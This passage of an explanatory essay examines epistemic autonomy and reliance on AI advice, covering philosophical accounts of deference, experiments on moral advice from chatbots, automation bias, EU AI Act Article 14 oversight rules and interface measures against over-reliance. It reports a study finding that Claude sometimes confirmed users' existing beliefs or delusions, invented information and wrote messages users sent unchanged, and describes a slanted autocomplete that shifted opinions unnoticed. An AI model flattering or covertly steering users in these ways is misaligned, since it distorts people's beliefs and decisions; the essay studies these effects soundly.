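A hypothetical participant would have answered 3 ("not sure") on the death penalty if she had written alone, but answers 4 after using the tool. The 4 is her opinion in the sense that she holds it and may vote on it. She can also defend it, using an argument about cruel punishment that the tool supplied. But she answered 4 only because the researchers happened to put her in the group with the tool, and she would probably deny that the tool affected her answer.

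An opinion can have an accidental cause and still be a person's own. Many people would have different political views if they had grown up in another family, but few would conclude that their views are not their own. An account of epistemic autonomy therefore has to distinguish influences that make a belief no longer a person's own from those that don't.

### Why nobody can think entirely unaided

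On the simplest account, people are autonomous when they work things out for themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, associates this ideal with Kant's maxim to "think for oneself" and argues that the ideal is hopeless. He believes smoking causes lung cancer, but he doesn't have the evidence. He could gather evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them, and he might never manage the mathematics needed for relativity. If he insisted on working everything out for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

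Experts depend on others just as heavily. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reports measurements of 47 particle events. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

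On his account, someone can rationally believe a claim if they have good reason to think another person has good reasons for it. He even thinks a layperson who recognises an expert should let the expert judge any objections. The main exceptions are experts who are biased, lying or protecting their colleagues. The warned participants in the Cornell experiment had this kind of reason to resist, but their views shifted as much as the other participants' did.

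Hardwig's argument supports relying on an AI adviser that is usually right about facts, if the user has good evidence that it is. But he also requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has evidence for the claim itself. A chatbot that reports cancer researchers' findings is one more link in such a chain. If it gives an answer that no person has worked out, the chain ends at the model, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can have reasons. The model's record of accuracy might still justify relying on it, as people rely on a thermometer.

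### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

If people can't avoid depending on others, perhaps they are autonomous when they manage that dependence well. Jonathan Matheson takes this approach in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* and considers it a misconception that autonomy means independence. J. Adam Carter and Neil Levy go further in a book published in October 2026. According to its description on BuyBookBook, they argue that the autonomy worth having requires dependence on other people and on tools.

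Someone who manages their reliance on an adviser still has to decide how much weight to give its advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* explains the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own weighing of the evidence. To see the case for this, suppose an adviser is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the adviser will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. The person scores 90% by always following the adviser, and less if she sometimes sticks to her own answer without a good way of choosing when.

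Jennifer Lackey objects that a person should add an expert's opinion to her other evidence, not replace that evidence with it. In this example, Lackey's approach leads to the same answers as setting one's own judgement aside, because the adviser is right in 79% of the disagreements, but the levels of confidence differ. On Lackey's approach, the person should be 79% sure of the adviser's answer when her own judgement goes against it and about 95% sure when the two agree, whereas someone who has set her own judgement aside will be 90% sure every time.

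The answers differ when the person has unusually strong evidence of her own. If she is 99% reliable on some point, such as whether she has ever had an operation, an adviser who contradicts her has only about an 8% chance of being right. Lackey worries that people who have set their own reasons aside have no basis for rejecting an outrageous claim. A defender of Zagzebski could answer that an outrageous claim shows that the source is not an authority on that question, but the person needs her own reasons to recognize that the claim is outrageous.

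Lackey's approach suits language models better, because they can solve very hard problems and still make mistakes that a user could spot. On her approach, Schwartz should have counted his failed search for the Varghese decision as evidence. Her approach is little help to someone with no evidence of their own, such as a patient who has never heard of false positives.

### Beliefs that bypass a person's abilities

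Carter's earlier work concerns beliefs that people acquire without using their own abilities. In a well-known thought experiment, a device in a man's head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he doesn't know why he has them. According to Tweedt's *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's 2022 book of the same name, Carter argues that even a true and justified belief is not knowledge if an external device compelled it. In a stronger version, the device also reshapes the man's other dispositions so that the new beliefs fit with them. Critics reply that knowledge needs no separate autonomy requirement, because it already has to come from a person's own abilities.

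An ordinary chatbot answer passes either way, because the user reads a sentence, understands at least what it literally says, and can question it or close the window. A chatbot that is usually right is therefore very different from the implant, even when its user accepts everything it writes.

The slanted autocomplete is closer to the implant, since people didn't notice its influence and couldn't resist it when warned. But it worked through arguments they read and understood. If the arguments alone had changed their minds, this would have been ordinary persuasion. The weaker effect of the fixed list suggests that the arguments weren't the only cause, though people may also have paid more attention to arguments that appeared while they were writing.

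### Being able to answer for a belief

In *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, Tanesini proposes a third account, on which people are autonomous if they are answerable for their beliefs, meaning that they can give reasons for them and seriously consider the alternatives. The account doesn't require people to be right, or even careful. For example, someone who goes sailing without checking the forecast has judged badly, but she is answerable for the decision if she was able to consider staying at home.

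Tanesini contrasts a guru's indoctrinated follower with a person who accepts a friend's word. The follower may be able to recite reasons for the guru's teachings but can no longer consider that the guru might be wrong. The person who accepts her friend's word is still autonomous if she could consider reasons not to trust the friend. This autonomy also matters to other people because, in Tanesini's view, only someone who is answerable for a belief can properly vouch for it to others.

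By this standard, a patient who accepts the correct 2% from a chatbot can be autonomous without understanding the arithmetic. She needs some reason to trust the chatbot on such questions, and she must be able to take a doctor's disagreement seriously. The participant who answered 4 on the death penalty is a harder case. She can defend her view and consider the opposite one, so she seems answerable for the opinion itself. But when asked whether the tool affected it, she gives the wrong answer.

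### Moral advice that seems good enough

Hardwig limited his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and many philosophers think moral claims are different. Someone who believes eating meat is wrong only because a priest or a professor said so seems to be missing something, even if the belief is true. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people who follow a model's moral advice are responding to its reasons or just to its recommendation.

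All three of their studies used GPT-4o and everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would sell online for $300. In Study 1, 189 people read the same advice labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Selfish advice made answers roughly 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than altruistic advice did. The label made no clear difference, although people rated the human as more reliable. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) similarly reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

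In Study 2, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI and then answered again with its advice. For half of them, AdviceAI gave absurd replies during the tryout, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. People rated this version much lower, but its later advice about the dilemma was just as persuasive. The gap between the effects of altruistic and selfish advice was about 24 points for the good version and 29 for the absurd one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

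In Study 3, all 663 participants received a selfish recommendation. Some were given sensible reasons for it, some only a restatement of the dilemma, and some ridiculous reasons involving fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, while the one with ridiculous reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between giving sensible reasons and giving none, and concluded that people follow a recommendation if it "seems good enough".

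The evidence that reasons add nothing is weaker than this suggests. The two groups together moved by 8.4 points, so if they were about the same size, the group with sensible reasons moved by about 10. That is more than the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. The bare recommendation was also to sell the laptop "for more money", which is already a reason. Still, most of the effect did not depend on GPT-4o's four-sentence arguments.

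These participants were not following Zagzebski's advice. On average they moved only part of the way towards the recommendation, which is more like adding it to their own view than replacing that view, and they rejected it when the reasons were silly. But they paid little attention to the adviser's record, which both Zagzebski and Lackey would consider important. Checking only for obvious nonsense does not protect someone from a bad recommendation that sounds sensible.

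### Users who hand over their decisions

In experiments, researchers decide what advice people get. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for loss of control in about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, leads to value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or leads to actions that don't fit their values.

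A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so the study mostly measured the potential for such effects. Software removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential distortion | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
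| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare. Moderate and severe cases together made up at most 1.9% of conversations, and less if some conversations appear in more than one row. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development. Distorted beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already thought. Distorted actions often involved complete scripts, such as messages to a romantic partner that users apparently sent unchanged.

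Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed an action that didn't fit the user's values. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later said "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret a message won't go back to tell the chatbot.

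Unlike the essay writers, these users asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but stayed high when users had adopted a false belief and apparently didn't know it. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether this was because Claude, its users or their habits of giving feedback changed.

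The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". As with the rare disease in the medical example, even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. If Claude wrongly rated just 0.05% of all conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of the conversations with that rating would be false alarms. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low. The study also covered only one company's consumer chatbot, looked at each conversation separately, and mostly involved models that Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones.

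### Which dependence is harmless

Sharma and colleagues sensibly don't count deference itself as disempowering, nor the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars. But they judge a conversation by its outcome. By that standard, a careful patient is disempowered if her normally reliable chatbot misleads her once, though she has lost no control over her thinking, while someone who accepts every answer without question is empowered as long as the answers are true and fit their values. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' idea of epistemia has the opposite fault, since it makes ordinary trust in a timetable look defective.

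Tanesini's account separates these cases best if it requires people to answer for their reliance as well as their beliefs. They should be able to say roughly what they are relying on, why, and what would make them stop. The careful patient can do this, and so could many participants in the puzzle experiments, who had reason to expect right answers from a chatbot. The user who tells Claude "I can't think for myself" and asks for the next message cannot, even though nothing has bypassed their abilities in Carter's sense. Matheson recommends managing one's reliance well, which is a higher standard, because people can manage their reliance badly and still be able to answer for it.

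The essay writers fail this test in part, since most of them denied an influence that the experiment showed. A fairer requirement is that people can reconsider an opinion once they learn what influenced it, because requiring them to know everything that has shaped their opinions would be too strict. The researchers told some participants about the slant, which gave them a chance to reconsider, but the shift remained. These participants may have been unable to undo it, or they may have thought again and found the arguments good. Researchers could investigate this by asking such people to write the best case for the other side and then rate the issue again.

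### Many people and a few models

Even people who can answer for their reliance may be worse off as a group if they all rely on the same adviser. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of a model that is right 90% of the time, each person's chance of being right rises to 90%, but the majority's falls to 90%, because everyone is wrong whenever the model is.

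The 98% is optimistic, since people who read the same newspapers share mistakes too. A model that was right 99% of the time would also improve the group's result. But Lackey's approach would not restore the lost variety. A person who is right 60% of the time and disagrees with the model that is right 90% of the time should still think the model has an 86% chance of being right, so all 101 people would vote the same way. Those who had disagreed with the model would be less confident, but a vote doesn't record confidence.

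On questions such as the death penalty, there may be no right answer for a model to give, so a better model would not solve the problem. Readers can usually identify a newspaper's slant and buy a different paper. According to The Star, a London think tank claimed in 2024 to have found a left-leaning bias in 23 out of 24 AI systems' answers to policy questions. If that is right, switching to another chatbot might make little difference. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but a half-point shift in opinion just after writing an essay does not show that someone would vote differently.

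Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. If the 101 voters likewise voted before consulting the model, their judgements would stay independent, and they could still compare the result with the model's answer.

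## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and measures meant to keep people checking

Naaman chose his own precaution, but for some consequential uses of AI, the European Union has decided not to leave such precautions to individuals. Its AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 14 names automation bias as a tendency those people should know about.

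### What Article 14 requires, and when

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness, marking exams and helping officials decide on welfare benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the provision, the company that provides a high-risk system must make it possible for the people assigned to oversee it to:

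1. understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults;
2. "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override its output;
5. stop it.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

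The article covers only people an organisation has assigned to oversee a high-risk system. It does not cover a student with a maths problem, a lawyer like Schwartz or a patient who asks a general chatbot about a test result. The endoscopists' polyp-marking software would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means for a law to name a psychological bias. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, which is a much weaker duty than preventing it. A provider might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough, and Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong outputs overseers may accept.

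As of December 2026, Article 14 is law but does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for the uses in Annex III on August 2, 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The law also weakened a separate duty on staff training, so that companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

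### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they can't automate, which are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Their skills also fade without practice, yet they have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong.

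Bainbridge noticed another problem that applies to AI advice. If a computer makes a decision because it can do so better than the operator, the operator can't check the decision properly and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. She suggested that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in operator training, since their operators get so little practice.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. With Mark Burdick, they tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. It was usually right, and the students could always check it against gauges that were never wrong. The researchers measured two kinds of error:

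- **Omission:** missing an event because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% of the same events for students without it.
- **Commission:** following a wrong recommendation even though the gauges contradicted it. Students with the aid did this about 65% of the time.

Most experiments on chatbots measure errors of commission. A lawyer who overlooks a dissenting opinion because an AI summary left it out makes an error of omission. This kind of error is harder to catch because the summary contains no false sentence.

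In a 2000 follow-up by the same group with Bonnie Rosenblatt, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. The result for crews is a reason to doubt the Act's two-person rule. The rule requires separate checks, which should work better than two people sharing a screen, but both checkers may still see the system's match before they look at the faces.

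### Green's objection, and how to test it

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what such policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of the system's advice don't reliably help with either problem. He concludes that the policies do harm because they legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a system with known faults on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes, then blame the official for any that get through. Weizenbaum had a similar worry about officials who were decision-makers in name only.

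Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. If oversight can be tested, as this proposal assumes, designers can also improve it, which suggests a reply to his first claim. Airports already test baggage screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, which could make such tests a normal part of compliance.

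A test would have to count good advice that overseers reject as well as bad advice that they catch. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. An official who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 of them. If she also overturns 4% of the 950 right decisions, she adds 38 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to 68. In general, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

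c × e > f × (1 − e),

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the overseer corrects and f is the share of its right decisions that she spoils. Here she would have to spoil fewer than about 2.1% of the right decisions. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, and an agency might reasonably accept several needless payments to avoid one wrongful refusal. But it shows why a measure that only makes overseers more suspicious can backfire, especially when the system is accurate.

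### Committing to an answer, or waiting for one

The best-known attempt to make people think about AI advice is an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). They asked 199 people online to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates, which participants could see in the photograph.

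Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they have to think. One made people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, as Naaman does. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

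With the forcing designs, people followed wrong suggestions about the main ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The last column is calculated from the other two, so its figures are approximate.

| Group | All questions | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
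| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 67% |

The forcing designs improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and seem to have reduced it slightly when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer committing first over waiting.

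Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on five-point scales), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlations showing that people who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. These correlations could also mean that trusting people check less whatever the design.

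The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the whole answer right, including the substitute, 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier part of the task, finding the main ingredient.

Later work suggests that a delay may be most useful for people who trust the AI highly. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing a recommendation before deciding, and this reduced over-reliance. When trust was below 5, the system displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before its recommendation, but this didn't make people use good advice more.

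Delays also have drawbacks outside the laboratory. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits made chatbot users less likely to ask further questions. A company whose customers can leave has little reason to add a delay, but a hospital or welfare office could require one.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are the measure closest to what Article 14 requires. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using three experiments about an invented disease. Participants judged whether each of 60 tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones, which determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI labelled every sample and was wrong on ten, all with the same nearly even mix of dark and light cells. Participants then judged 25 samples without the AI.

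In Experiment 1, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. Experiments 2 and 3, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows error rates on the kind of sample the AI got wrong and on samples with the opposite mix, which it got right.

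| Experiment and group | AI wrong | AI right | AI switched off, samples it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: told 80% correct | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: warned | about 17% | 6% | about 14% |
| 2: not warned | about 30% | 6% | about 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: never had AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

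In the first two experiments, the warnings made participants less likely to accept wrong advice and had little effect on whether they accepted right advice. In Experiment 3, the warning from Experiment 2 had no significant effect while the AI was on. In Experiment 1, the group told the error rate did not differ significantly from the group told the accuracy, though Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better.

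They also conclude from Experiment 3 that the warning protected people after the AI was off, because warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had never had the AI, while unwarned participants did. This is weak evidence that the warning made the difference, since the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

The most important result for Article 14 is that an overseer can "remain aware" that a system makes mistakes and still over-rely on it. In Experiment 3, more than 80% of participants in both groups with AI said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. Those who noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%. Yet the two groups accepted about a third of its wrong labels on a task that people without AI did almost perfectly.

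The experiment also gives some support to the reply to Green. The AI alone was wrong on 17% of the samples, while people using it got about 6% wrong, so these overseers removed most of its errors. But people without AI got only about 3% wrong, so an agency that cared only about accuracy should not have used the AI for this task. Whether to use the AI is the sort of question Green wants agencies to answer before they appoint an overseer.

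### Disclaimers, highlighted words and implied answers

A chatbot's argument is very different from a label in a two-way classification task. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three measures with 400 people, using text from GPT-4o. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered first, saw the model's advice, and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

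**A disclaimer** under each answer reminded people to verify it. On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed less of the wrong advice and more of the right advice than people who didn't. It was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio between the two, and it had no such effect on the jar estimates. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a message that appears under every answer.

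**Highlighting** marked words in red or pink when the model had given them a low probability. On the logic questions, people followed less of the wrong advice and apparently less of the right advice too, although the second decrease could be due to chance. On the jars, they became significantly less willing to adopt good estimates in full. A low probability for a word doesn't always mean low confidence in the claim, because two words such as "shows" and "suggests" might both do. Wording that matched a model's confidence in the whole answer did more to help readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study tell right answers from wrong ones.

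**Implied answers** left out the conclusion. The text argued for one of the options without naming it, or gave the steps of an estimate without the final multiplication. When the advice was wrong, people stuck to their own answers more often on both tasks. But they took much longer, and on the jar task they ignored more good advice by one of the measures, perhaps because some didn't bother to multiply.

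None of the three measures significantly changed how many logic questions people got right. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the model's advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the better of their own answer and the model's. There were only two questions of each kind, so the differences between measures may also depend on the particular questions.

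### Asking people about the AI's plan

Some systems now write a plan before they do a task, and a user could catch a mistake in the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing or misplaced step. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some got no questions.

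According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who got them accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who got the "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that either kind of question helps. The questions also did not clearly change how often people rejected sound drafts.

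Participants found the "what if" questions, which resemble the changed-facts test in Hills's list, more helpful. But Ghosh and colleagues scored only whether people found the planted errors, and a participant could have understood the plan better and still missed the error planted in it.

### More caution or more understanding

None of these experiments asked people to explain an answer or apply it to a new case, so people may have improved only by becoming more cautious. Vicente and Matute came closest to testing what people could do alone when they switched off the AI and had people continue making judgements. Even then, a good result meant that people had kept an ability they already had. Among the measures described earlier, the hint-giving tutor kept students' test scores from falling, and pay with feedback probably worked partly by making people try harder.

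Caution helps most when a person can find the right answer by looking again. Participants could see the whole meal in the photograph and the colours in the tissue sample. An official who oversees a credit-scoring system can't see whether an applicant will repay a loan, and may not find out for years. A ten-second pause gives her time to think but no new evidence. But she could check whether the system used the right income or counted a debt the applicant has already paid. A provider can make that possible by showing each score alongside the facts behind it, with links to the source documents.
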